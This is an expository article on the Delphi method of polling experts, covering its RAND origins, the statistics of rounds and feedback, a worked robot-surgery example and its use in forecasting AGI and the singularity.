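# The Delphi Method for Forecasting Transformative Technology and the Singularity

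## The Delphi method and the idea of the singularity

The Delphi method forecasts by polling experts in two or more rounds. Each member of the panel answers a questionnaire in private. A facilitator, the person or team running the poll, summarises the estimates and the reasons behind them and sends the summary back without names. The panel then answers again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, developed the method in the early 1950s for military planning, and in the 1960s companies and public agencies began using it to forecast technology. Forecasters have since asked expert panels about machines more intelligent than any person. Some of those questions touch on the "singularity", a period in which machines would improve machines so fast that past trends would no longer be a guide to the future.

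Many forecasts rest on counting past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year by counting how many similar houses burned in past years. Nobody can forecast the first machine to match human intelligence this way, because there are no earlier cases. Olaf Helmer, a logician at RAND and one of the Delphi method's inventors, thought long-range planners ordinarily face this problem. Helmer (1967) wrote in *Analysis of the Future* that the projections behind public policy come largely from individuals' personal expectations, since no well-established theory supplies them. A formal model still depends on judgment, because somebody has to choose the inputs, decide whether the model applies to the case and interpret the output. Planners could wait for a proper theory, but Helmer preferred to collect experts' intuitions and use them as systematically as possible.

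The value of such intuitions depends on the evidence behind them. In *The Delphi Method*, Helmer's colleague Norman Dalkey (1969) placed statements on a rough scale of evidence, from well-confirmed knowledge, through a broad area of opinion with some basis for belief, to speculation with little or no backing. Delphi is a tool for the middle category, opinion. Dalkey doubted that decision-makers gain much from refined speculation, and he thought long-range forecasting sat in the area of opinion "and possibly worse". The value of a Delphi date for superhuman machines therefore depends first on whether it is opinion or speculation, and only then on the polling procedure.

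Helmer objected to pooling expert opinion through round-table discussion because the result tends to be a compromise, unduly shaped by the supposed authority of one member, the loudest voice, the pull of the majority, and people's reluctance to abandon opinions they have stated in public. Studies summarised in Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) supported some of this. They found that the member who talks most has a strong influence on the group's view, and that success in swaying the group has no significant correlation with competence on the problem. Dalkey also complained of "noise", meaning talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group but does not help solve the problem. Relying on a single adviser is no safer, since equally competent experts often give quite different answers and the choice among them may come down to friendship or reputation.

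### What the four features are for

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four features that a poll must have to count as a Delphi: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Each addresses a problem that arises in meetings.

Anonymity reduces the influence of status and oratory. The panellists write their answers separately and do not learn who gave which estimate, so they have to judge each argument in the summary without knowing whether it came from a department head or a new recruit. Repeated rounds make it easier to back down. After seeing the others' answers, panellists answer the same question again, and they can change their estimates without losing face because the others don't know what they were before. The two features work together, because panellists who answered repeatedly under their own names would still be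 embarrassed to change their minds.

Controlled feedback is the summary that the facilitator sends to panellists between rounds. It leaves out irrelevant material and covers every panellist's estimate, including those of people who would have kept quiet in a meeting. Fuller versions also include rationales, the written reasons panellists give for their estimates. But controlling the feedback gives the facilitator a good deal of power. The common causes of failure listed in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a handbook of the technique, include facilitators imposing their own preconceptions on the panel and leaving disagreements unexplored until the dissenters drop out and an artificial consensus remains.

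The statistical group answer is a number that the facilitator calculates from the final round. Nobody has to sign a joint statement, so there is less reason to compromise for the sake of finishing. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion on the last round as the normal outcome. (He counted three features, because he treated rounds and feedback as one, but he was describing the same procedure.)

These remedies are partial. A panellist who sees that the group's estimate is twenty years from their own may feel pressure to move toward the majority, even though its members are anonymous. Rowe and Wright suspect that purely statistical feedback can encourage the group pressure that Delphi was meant to prevent, which is one reason they want feedback to include rationales. A poll in which experts answer once, without seeing anyone else's answers, avoids that pressure but gives them no chance to learn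 from one another. Most polls about machine superintelligence have been one-round surveys of this kind, so strictly speaking they are not Delphi studies.

Delphi studies usually report the group's answer as the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. They usually measure disagreement by the quartile range, the interval that holds the middle half of the answers.

Dalkey pointed out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. This guarantee is weak, because a panel that is wrong by a factor of ten will have a median that is wrong by a similar amount. For questions about dates, though, the median has a practical advantage over the mean, because a facilitator cannot average an answer of "never"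 but can still rank it last.

### The bombing experiment

The first well-known use of the Delphi method concerned an event with no precedent. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) connects the rise of the expert at RAND with the atomic bomb, which left strategists without a theory of the war they were supposed to plan for. The Yale strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly told his wife, after reading about Hiroshima, that everything he had written was obsolete.

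The Air Force sponsored the work under the name Project Delphi, which Dalkey later called misleading because the procedure was hardly oracular. The experimenters asked their panel to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best set of American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) describes a panel of seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The bombs were of 20 kilotons, and output had to fall to a quarter of its level at the time. The paper reports that first-round answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, with a median of 200. After five rounds, about a week apart, they ran from 167 to 360, with a median of 276, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest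 had fallen from 100 to about 2.

The first-round figures also show why facilitators prefer the median. The seven answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 with a median of 200, so the mean must have been at least about 820. Had the group used the mean, one expert's answer would have raised its estimate to more than four times the median.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) publicly described the experiment much later, in a management journal. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the original report dates from November 1951 and stayed top secret for ten years. Dalkey recalled that he and Helmer added repeated questioning with feedback in 1953, so the exact year is in doubt.

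Nobody can say whether 276 was a good estimate, because it was never tested. The experiment showed that a panel starting very far apart could end close together, but not that its final estimate was accurate. Mukherjee notes that the experts were free to talk to one another during the week between rounds, and that they may have agreed on a completely wrong number. Dalkey listed three things that could make estimates converge in any Delphi: social pressure, a second look at the problem, and information passing from one panellist to another. Convergence caused by social pressure gives no reason to trust the result more.

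There were still good reasons to ask experts. Linstone and Turoff observe that the alternative would have required costly data collection and computer models almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s, and that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would have dominated the output anyway. The experts' reasoning also provided the outline of a strategic bombing model, a by-product that Dalkey valued highly and that others later worked out in detail. The method reached readers outside defence through a 1964 RAND forecast of long-range trends in science and technology.

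### Why expert judgement might count as evidence

*On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960) became the philosophical defence of the Delphi method against the objection that an orderly collection of guesses is not science. Helmer, who appears there under his longer surname, wrote it with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. The paper starts from the premise that science aims to explain past events and predict future ones objectively. In the exact sciences, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An astronomer who explains last year's eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon could have used the same derivation to predict it.

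The authors held that this symmetry between prediction and explanation breaks down in engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. An experienced doctor may correctly predict that a patient will recover without being able to derive the recovery from any law, while a historian may explain a revolution with facts that would not have let anyone foresee it. If prediction and explanation have different requirements, prediction can have its own tools, and they counted the systematic use of expert judgement among these. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, describe the opposing doctrine that a proper prediction must follow by strict logic from general laws. Helmer rejected this doctrine and gave a central place to local, tacit and personal knowledge.

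The argument seems right, but it only removes an objection in principle to using experts. It does not show that any particular expert predicts well. The doctor's tacit knowledge comes from many patients whose outcomes the doctor later learned. An AI researcher has plenty of relevant experience with existing systems, but has never seen a civilisation acquire superhuman machines. Helmer conceded that it is far from obvious what makes somebody an expert, and that data on a person's degree of expertise may be hard to get. Linstone and Turoff describe the 1960 paper's foundation as largely Lockean, after John Locke, by which they mean roughly that agreement among competent observers is the mark of truth. They thought this foundation adequate for typical technology forecasts, but it is less suited to cases where the observers agree about something none of them has observed.

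### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and the singularity are distinct ideas, though popular writing often treats them as names for one event. AGI is AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is a higher level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The singularity is a change in the pace of events, rather than a level of ability.

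The idea behind the singularity goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would more likely than not build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

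The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He described the singularity as the point at which we have to discard our models of the world because minds greater than ours are driving events. He expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years and saw several routes to it, including improving the human brain through biology, which would not require an intelligent machine.

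Good's chain of reasoning has a gap. That a machine can design a better machine does not settle how quickly the next improvement comes. Bostrom made the missing quantity explicit by writing the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort and skill applied to improving it (which he called optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). Call intelligence *I* and recalcitrance *R*, and suppose that the system does all the work on itself, so that the effort is proportional to *I*. Then, in suitable units,

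d*I*/d*t* = *I* / *R*.

If *R* stays constant, *I* grows exponentially, which may be very fast but is a steady trend that a forecaster could extrapolate. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth is linear. If *R* falls in proportion as *I* rises, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*², whose solution reaches infinity at a finite time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Since nothing physical becomes infinite, it shows only that the equation must fail before that date. Much of the disagreement about whether a singularity will follow AGI is about *R*.

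AGI, superintelligence and the singularity need not arrive together. AGI could improve slowly after it arrives, with superintelligence following over decades and no obvious break from earlier trends. Bostrom called this a slow takeoff. Or machines might greatly speed up AI research while still doing badly at other kinds of intellectual work, and the pace of change would then jump before AGI.

### Why a poll has to choose one of them

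Suppose a facilitator asks seven panellists when machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence. Four take this to mean AGI and answer 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2040. The other three take it to mean the singularity and answer 2050, 2070 and never. The median of all seven answers is 2040, but the median is 2033 for the AGI group and 2070 for the singularity group, so 2040 is a poor answer to either question.

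A second round can make this worse. If the feedback contains only the median and the quartile range, panellists in both camps may drift towards 2040, and the panel will appear to be reaching agreement even though the misunderstanding remains. Sharing rationales would probably reveal it, since a panellist who writes about coding benchmarks is clearly discussing something different from one who writes about runaway self-improvement. Helmer reported that in a few Delphi studies the answers clustered around two values, and thought that the panellists might have been using different data or interpreting the same data differently. Linstone and Turoff also list the lack of a common interpretation of the scales among the reasons Delphi studies go wrong.

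The choice also affects whether anyone can check the forecast. A facilitator can ask when a machine will pass a stated set of tests for AGI, and judges can decide whether one has, even if people still disagree about whether the tests were the right ones. RAND's experimenters took this approach in the 1960s when they asked a panel for the year in which a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, where "comprehend" meant only responding to the printed questions. Superintelligence is harder to test for, because the examiners would be setting problems for something more capable than themselves. The singularity is harder still, because it means that earlier trends have failed. A trend can look broken for a year or two and then resume, so judges could confirm a date only in hindsight.

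A facilitator interested in all three can ask first for the date of AGI and then for the interval between AGI and whatever comes next. Most surveys of AI researchers have focused on the first question, often using the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they do not all define in the same way.

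## How a two-round poll is run

After choosing an event to ask about, the facilitator drafts and pilots the question, recruits a panel, runs the rounds and writes a report. RAND's early polls often had more than two rounds. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes a poll of four questionnaires on the world's population in 2000. Panellists gave estimates on the first, reasons on the second and criticisms of one another's reasons on the third. On the fourth, they read the counter-arguments and gave a final figure. A two-round poll has only one exchange in which panellists can share reasons and reconsider their estimates, so a mistake at any step is harder to correct.

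Suppose a facilitator plans to ask seven people when robots will take over routine surgery.

### Drafting and piloting the question

A facilitator's first draft of a question might be "When will robots replace surgeons?" One panellist could take this to mean the first operation a robot performs alone, and another could take it to mean the retirement of the last surgeon. A better draft, which hospital records could settle, is "By what year is it 50% likely that robots working without a surgeon's guidance will perform at least half of all appendix operations in at least one country?"

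The organisers of Japan's national technology survey handle a similar ambiguity by asking for two dates. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, explain that respondents gave one year for technical realisation, when a technology becomes feasible somewhere in the world, perhaps only in a laboratory, and another for its practical use in society. The gap was most often about five years, so if a question does not specify which date to give, answers can differ by several years even when respondents agree.

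Small changes in wording can greatly change people's answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. They advise defining terms briefly, avoiding emotive words, leaving out irrelevant detail and giving both sides of a choice (the chance of survival as well as the chance of death). They also recommend checking that a panellist's probabilities are consistent. For example, a panellist who answers 2040 to the surgery question should also put the chance that robots will *not* have reached the mark by 2040 at 50%. Someone who says 20% has misunderstood the question or has not thought it through.

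In the classical Delphi, the first round is open. Panellists list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator turns the list into a questionnaire. Most facilitators now skip the open round. Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020), in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, compromised by drafting their statements about the future from expert interviews and a workshop.

The facilitator then pilots the questionnaire with a few people. Homberg (2026), in *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*, advises including someone from each subgroup of a mixed panel, since engineers and surgeons may read the same term differently. The pilot also shows how long the questionnaire takes. Homberg cites a recommended limit of 30 minutes per round from *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment* (Belton, MacDonald and colleagues,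 2019).

### Recruiting and keeping the panel

Facilitators look for experts through publications, committee membership, professional roles and personal networks. Homberg recommends at least two people from each relevant group, and preferably three, so that the panel does not lose a group's point of view if one person leaves. With a minimum of two, a panel of seven can cover at most three groups, as the surgery panel does with three surgeons, two engineers and two regulators.

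Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge. Experiments with groups of 3 to 11 people found no clear effect of size on accuracy, and the upper limit is based as much on the work of handling answers as on evidence about forecasts. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues list other recommendations ranging from 5–10 people to 15–60, while national surveys use thousands. A large panel adds little work for its members if they see only a median, but each new member adds to the reading if they have to read everyone's reasons.

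Belton and colleagues tested whether that reading becomes too much. They recruited 252 people online, asked each for yes-or-no forecasts on ten topical questions, and then showed them six to 18 other answers with reasons. Participants rated the work as moderately demanding, at a median of 53 out of 100 on a standard workload scale, and their ratings did not rise significantly with group size. In the largest groups, though, participants found varied arguments more demanding than reworded versions of the same one. The reasons were short and the participants were not specialists, so the result is weak evidence about a panel whose members each write a page. In a related experiment, reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that people changed their minds more often in small and large groups than in middle-sized ones, but group size had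 no effect on how much they changed for the better.

Dropout is the usual problem, partly because a poll takes so long. Homberg allows eight to ten weeks per round, including reminders and holidays, which makes four or five months for two rounds. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, used a three-round Delphi to write a reporting guideline for Delphi studies. They invited 1,072 people who had published Delphi research, of whom 91 completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third. Even among people who study the method, about two in five of those who started did not finish. Belton and colleagues note that panellists with dissenting views are more likely to leave, so the losses may not be random. A facilitator can recruit replacements, but Homberg asks that they have comparable expertise, that they learn what has happened so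 far, and that the report disclose them.

### Collecting the first answers

Each panellist privately forecasts a year and gives a rationale. Some facilitators also ask panellists to rate their own competence. Brown's procedure uses a scale from 1 to 4 for each question, with 1 for the questions on which the panellist feels most competent. The table shows the surgery panel's answers in both rounds.

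| Panellist | First answer | Main reason | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 2029 | A small country short of surgeons could switch in a few years | 2030 |
| Engineer B | 2031 | Appendix removal is a standardised operation | 2033 |
| Engineer C | 2034 | The machines need a few more years of practice | 2035 |
| Surgeon D | 2040 | Hospitals replace equipment slowly | 2038 |
| Surgeon E | 2045 | Robots will struggle with unusual anatomy | 2042 |
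| Regulator F | 2060 | Regulators will demand long trials | 2050 |
| Regulator G | 2090 | Courts and patients will insist on a surgeon in charge | 2090 |

The first-round median is 2040, and the quartile range runs from 2031 to 2060. Real answers often cluster more than these, because people like round numbers. In the first round of Japan's tenth survey, the median date for technical realisation was exactly 2020 or 2025 for about two-thirds of the topics.

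Panellists often give weak rationales at this step. "Technology is moving fast" gives the others nothing to check, and a facilitator who accepts it will have little to send back to the panel. It helps to ask each panellist for the fact or assumption that would most change their answer.

### Summarising and sending back

The facilitator now has to summarise seven years and seven reasons on one page for busy readers. The years are easy to summarise, but the reasons need care, because over-editing can remove the part that would have changed somebody's mind. If the summary reduced Surgeon A's point to "optimism about adoption", the other panellists would not learn that the question requires only one country, perhaps a small one, to switch. Regulator F, for example, may have been thinking of the United States. Homberg recommends keeping the reasons close to the original wording for this kind of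 purpose, so that panellists can recognise and reconsider their own arguments.

In the classical Delphi, only panellists whose estimates fall outside the quartiles give their reasons, which here would mean Surgeon A and Regulator G. Rowe and Wright prefer to hear from everybody, because people with similar dates can have different reasons. Surgeons D and E gave dates only five years apart, but D is worried about hospital budgets and E about anatomy, so news of a cheap new robot should change D's estimate more than E's.

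A facilitator can send back numbers, reasons, or both. Numbers are quick to read but give panellists no reason to change their forecasts except that others disagree. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked one group to answer again without feedback, showed a second group its averages, and showed a third the others' reasons without averages. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved most.

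From this and other work, Rowe and Wright recommend sending back the panel's mean or median together with a rationale from every panellist. Their own experiment did not test that combination. The support for it comes from a 1974 study by R. J. Best, which found some evidence that averages with reasons work better than averages alone. None of these comparisons shows that adding the average to a good set of reasons helps, and it might hurt if panellists look at the number and skim the reasons.

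Facilitators also disagree about whether to show panellists how their own answers compare with the group's. Homberg reports doubts about this because it takes time to prepare, adds to the reading and creates pressure to conform. Niederberger and colleagues returned each expert's previous answer, which can help because a panellist may not remember it two months later.

### Collecting the revisions

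In the second round, Regulator F moves from 2060 to 2050 after seeing that one small country is enough. The two engineers and Surgeon A read about long trials and make their estimates slightly later. Regulator G stays at 2090, having seen nothing that answers the point about courts.

The median is now 2038 and the quartile range runs from 2033 to 2050, so the range has shrunk from 29 years to 17. If robots reach the mark in 2032, the second median is six years too late, compared with eight for the first. But the first quartile range contained 2032 and the second does not, because Engineer B moved from 2031 to 2033 and pushed the lower quartile past the event. The second range is therefore more misleading to a reader who takes it as a margin of error.

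The range of the panellists' answers shows how much they disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. If all seven had answered 2038, the range would have had no width, although each of them might still have thought there was a one-in-four chance of the event by 2030. A facilitator who wants a range that is likely to contain the outcome has to ask for it separately, for example by asking for the years by which the event is 10% and 90% likely. Even then, the ranges tend to be too narrow. Rowe and Wright warn that people who name their middle year first tend to anchor on it and place the outer years too close to it.

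Dropout could have made the panel look even more united. If Regulator G had lost patience and left, the other six would have had a median between 2035 and 2038 and a quartile range from 2033 to 2042. The range would have narrowed from 17 years to nine, though none of the remaining panellists had changed an answer.

### What the second round did in Japan

Japan's tenth survey was much larger. In September 2014 the organisers asked experts about 932 possible developments in eight fields, and 4,309 people answered. In October they showed these people the first results and asked them again, and 1,933 (45%) replied. In previous surveys the second-round response had been above 80%. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore compared all the first-round answers with all the second-round answers, and separately compared the earlier and later answers of only the people who replied twice. They counted a date as moved,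 or a quartile range as narrower or wider, only if it changed by more than a year.

| Comparison | Date asked for | Median later | Median earlier | Range narrower | Range wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Technical realisation | 22% of topics | 6% | 41% | 9% |
| All respondents | Use in society | 25% | 6% | 57% | 9% |
| Returning respondents only | Technical realisation | 16% | 8% | 38% | 6% |
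| Returning respondents only | Use in society | 17% | 10% | 48% | 9% |

The median stayed the same in the second round for roughly seven topics in ten. When it changed, it usually moved later, typically by two or three years. The range narrowed far more often than the median changed, especially for use in society, which depends on laws, prices and habits as well as engineering. Many of the narrowed ranges were exactly five years wide. That may mean little more than that the panel had settled on two neighbouring multiples of five, since so many answers fell on round years.

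In the second round, returning respondents kept about 85% of their dates for technical realisation and 82% of their dates for use in society. Most of the revisions were towards the most common answer, so early dates moved later and distant dates moved earlier, sometimes by ten years or more.

The drift towards later dates looks smaller among returning respondents than in the full comparison, partly because those who dropped out had tended to give earlier dates in the first round than those who returned. Anyone comparing only the two published rounds would mistake some of this change in membership for a change of mind. The two groups' first-round medians for technical realisation were within a year of each other for only 49% of topics. Much of that gap could be chance, as each group averaged only about 30 answers per topic and the differences were statistically significant for about one topic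 in ten. But it was larger than the gap between the rounds, so Yokoo and Koshiba concluded that a second round needs a high response rate before anyone can learn much from it.

Feedback does not explain all of the narrowing between rounds. Brown describes a small 1964 RAND experiment in which a control group answered a set of factual questions twice without feedback. Its answers also converged, though less than those of the group that received feedback.

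Convergence can also hide useful minority views. Yokoo and Koshiba recall a Japanese survey from a few months before the 1986 discovery of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than physicists had thought likely. Some respondents had commented that a breakthrough could come early, but the pooled result could not reflect this. Partly for this reason, the organisers of the tenth survey based their main analysis on the first round, before the experts had seen one another's answers.

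### Combining the answers

The facilitator still has to turn the final answers into one forecast. For the surgery panel, the second-round median is 2038 and the mean is about 2045. Most of the difference comes from Regulator G's answer. When outliers are a problem, Rowe and Wright suggest using a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extreme values. Dropping the earliest and latest answers gives a trimmed mean of about 2040.

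These methods give every panellist the same weight. Giving more weight to people who rate their own knowledge highly would reward confidence as well as knowledge. Suppose that Surgeon A, Engineer C and Regulator G rate themselves 1, the top rating, and everyone else chooses a higher number. If the facilitator counts only these three, the answers are 2030, 2035 and 2090, and the median is 2035. If Surgeon A is more modest and chooses 2, only 2035 and 2090 remain, and the median moves 27 years later, to 2062. The problem is worse in a small panel, but it exists in any panel that uses self-rated weights.

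The research on self-ratings is mixed. Best found that people who rated themselves as experts were more accurate than those who did not, and Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment gave this some support. Four other studies found no relationship between self-ratings and measured expertise. An external measure of expertise worked better in one estimation task, but forecasters seldom have one because it requires a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes. With that much data, a statistical model may do better. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend weighting all panelists equally.

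### Stopping and reporting

A facilitator can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel agrees, or when the answers stop changing. Homberg favours fixing the number at the start, because continuing until everyone agrees commits the panel to an unknown amount of work. Rowe and Wright would continue until the answers are stable, and think three structured rounds are generally enough. The evidence for three rounds is limited. In one experiment the estimates improved until the fourth round, while in another they improved until the third and then got worse.

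A panel can be stable without agreeing. If Regulator G gives 2090 three times for the same stated reason, the disagreement is stable, and Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to run more rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus. A two-round poll shows only one set of changes. Six of the seven surgery panellists changed their answers between the rounds, and without a third round nobody can tell whether they would have changed them again.

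Facilitators who stop polling when experts reach consensus need to define consensus. Homberg finds that most publications set the threshold at 70% to 85% of experts agreeing with a statement. This kind of threshold suits a vote on what a medical course should contain, but it has no natural equivalent for dates. A facilitator asking for dates would have to choose a maximum width for the quartile range, and ought to choose it before seeing the answers.

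The report should let a reader reconstruct how the poll was run. Niederberger and colleagues found that published Delphi studies often leave out the form of the feedback, the reason for the number of rounds, the definition of consensus or the response rate in each round. Some authors call a single-round survey a Delphi. For the surgery poll, a good report would print the exact question, the medians and quartile ranges from both rounds, and the number of people who were invited and who dropped out. It would also include Regulator G's dissent and the reason for it, which a reader who knows something about liability law may find the most useful part.

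### Variants

Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists log in to a website, answer, and immediately see the current median, quartile range and reasons. They can return and revise as often as they like until the facilitator closes the poll. Brown expected something similar in 1968, when RAND was already connecting typewriter consoles to a shared computer for small experiments. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published a modern version in 2006, after DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for work on collecting judgments faster. The design saves months, and Yokoo and Koshiba suggest a similar arrangement to raise Japan's response rates. But panellists who log in on the first day see very few answers compared with those who log in on the last, so they are not all reacting to the same summary.

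In a policy Delphi, the facilitator seeks the widest range of positions and the arguments for each, without trying to narrow them. A policy Delphi on robot surgery might ask whether hospitals should permit operations without a surgeon present, and it would end with a set of opposing arguments instead of a forecast year.

In estimate-talk-estimate, also known as the nominal group technique, panellists write down private estimates, discuss them aloud, and then write down private final estimates, which the facilitator averages. The discussion lets Surgeon A explain the point about small countries in a minute and answer questions about it. But panellists are not anonymous while they talk, so fluent speakers regain some of the influence that Delphi takes away. Rowe and Wright reviewed comparisons of the two methods, of which two favoured estimate-talk-estimate, three found no notable difference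 and one favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright saw no compelling reason to prefer estimate-talk-estimate, and Delphi is cheaper because the panel never has to meet.

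## Whether the second round makes forecasts more accurate

A second round usually brings a panel's answers closer together, as it did in Japan's tenth survey. But the group's forecast can stay the same while the range narrows, which leaves its error unchanged.

### Why narrowing alone gains nothing

Suppose that the panel's mean estimate of a date is *m*, and that the event eventually happens at *T*. Writing *x* for each panellist's estimate in turn,

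(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*x* − *T*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the group mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. This follows from writing each individual's error, *x* − *T*, as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*), where *x* is the estimate, *m* is the group mean and *T* is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over the panel. The cross-terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Dalkey relied on the weaker result that the mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals.

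The squared error of a panel's mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Feedback that only pulls everyone towards the mean, without moving it, reduces both quantities by the same amount, so the mean forecast is no more accurate. For example, if three panellists answer 2030, 2040 and 2050 about an event that happens in 2045, their mean is five years early. If feedback moves the outer two answers to 2035 and 2045, the mean is still five years early.

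| Answers | Mean | Average squared error of individuals | Variance | Squared error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round: 2030, 2040, 2050 | 2040 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 25 |
| All move halfway to the mean: 2035, 2040, 2045 | 2040 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Only the earliest moves: 2039, 2040, 2050 | 2043 | 28.7 | 24.7 | 4 |

When everyone moves halfway, the panellists' individual forecasts improve, but the group's error stays at five years. When only the panellist furthest from the truth moves, the group's error falls to two years. If the panellist who answered 2050 had moved to 2041 instead, the range would have narrowed just as much, but the group's error would have grown to eight years. Dalkey pointed out that if every panellist moved exactly to the median, the median would not change either, so some panellists have to cross it for it to change.

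A second round therefore helps only if the right people move. Dalkey thought that they usually do. In the RAND trials, the "holdouts", who kept their first answers, tended to have been more accurate to begin with than the "swingers", who changed theirs. Suppose that a share *h* of the panel holds, with a mean answer of *H*, and that the rest, with a mean answer of *S*, move a fraction *c* of the way to the group mean. The group mean then shifts towards the holdouts by

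*c* × *h*(1 − *h*) × (*H* − *S*).

Since *h*(1 − *h*) is never more than a quarter, the shift is at most a quarter of the gap between the two subgroups, even if the swingers move all the way to the group mean. On this account, the second round should improve accuracy, but only slightly.

Dalkey found some improvement that movement towards the mean could not explain. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the right answer also moved more. Dalkey inferred that the truth had a weak pull on the students' answers and the median a much stronger one.

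Rowe and Wright later found the same pattern in a 1996 experiment: panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their forecasts less. They also considered a rival theory, that the panellists who change their forecasts are the least confident, whether or not they know least. A 1975 experiment found that confident panellists changed less, but the 1996 experiment found no such relationship. If the rival theory is true, a second round improves accuracy only when the more confident panellists also know more.

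### Errors that panellists share

Before an event happens, nobody knows *T*, and the useful question is how far the panel's mean is likely to miss. Suppose that each panellist's error has a standard deviation of σ. Suppose also that any two panellists' errors have a correlation of ρ, because the panellists have read the same papers and are extrapolating the same trends. The variance of the mean's error is then

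σ² × [(1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ],

where *n* is the number of panellists. The first part shrinks as the panel grows, but the second does not. If σ is 10 years and ρ is 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 5.8 years for 20 panellists and 5.5 for 200. Had their errors been independent, it would have been 2.2 years for 20 panellists and 0.7 for 200. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure ρ for a kind of event that has never happened.

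Exchanging estimates cannot remove an error that everyone on the panel shares, unless a panelist knows something that exposes it. The panel's range does not reveal the error either, because it measures only disagreement. In this example, the 20 answers would typically have a standard deviation of about 8.4 years. If feedback halved everyone's distance from the mean, that would fall to 4.2 years. A reader who divided 4.2 by the square root of 20, as textbooks advise for independent estimates, would put the standard error at less than one year, when it would still be 5.8 years.

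### The student trials

RAND tested the method in 1968 on students, mostly from UCLA, in groups of 11 to 30. The students answered almanac questions whose answers they were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the first round, they saw their group's median and quartiles and answered again.

Almanac questions are an imperfect test of forecasting because their answers already exist. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, therefore repeated the exercise with predictions. In May 1969 they divided 151 UCLA students into eight groups of about 20 and gave each group 20 of 40 questions about events up to about six months away. The questions included how many hijackings to Cuba there would be that summer and how long the first American on the moon would spend on its surface.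 Dalkey and Brown later found usable answers to 32 of the questions. The table shows how the group medians changed between the first and second rounds.

| Trial | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions, 1968 | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Short-range predictions, 1969 | 45 | 69 | 14 |

When a median changed, it improved 64% of the time on the almanac questions and 76% of the time on the predictions. None of the 11 groups in the first trial had more medians get worse than improve. But the 128 results in the second trial are weaker evidence than 128 independent results would be, because four groups answered each question and probably made similar mistakes.

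The gains were also small. Dalkey and Brown measured a group's error as the natural logarithm of the ratio between its median and the true answer, ignoring the sign. For the groups that gave single estimates of the predictions, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, so a typical median went from being wrong by a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 2.6. The groups' first medians for the length of the moonwalk, which lasted 135 minutes, were wrong by a factor of about five on average.

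The spread of answers shrank much more than the error. On 29 of the 32 predictions, the ratio of the group's error to its standard deviation rose between the rounds, which Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. In the first round, questions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.63 for the predictions and 0.39 for almanac questions). To judge how much to trust a Delphi forecast, readers should therefore look at the spread before feedback as well as after it.

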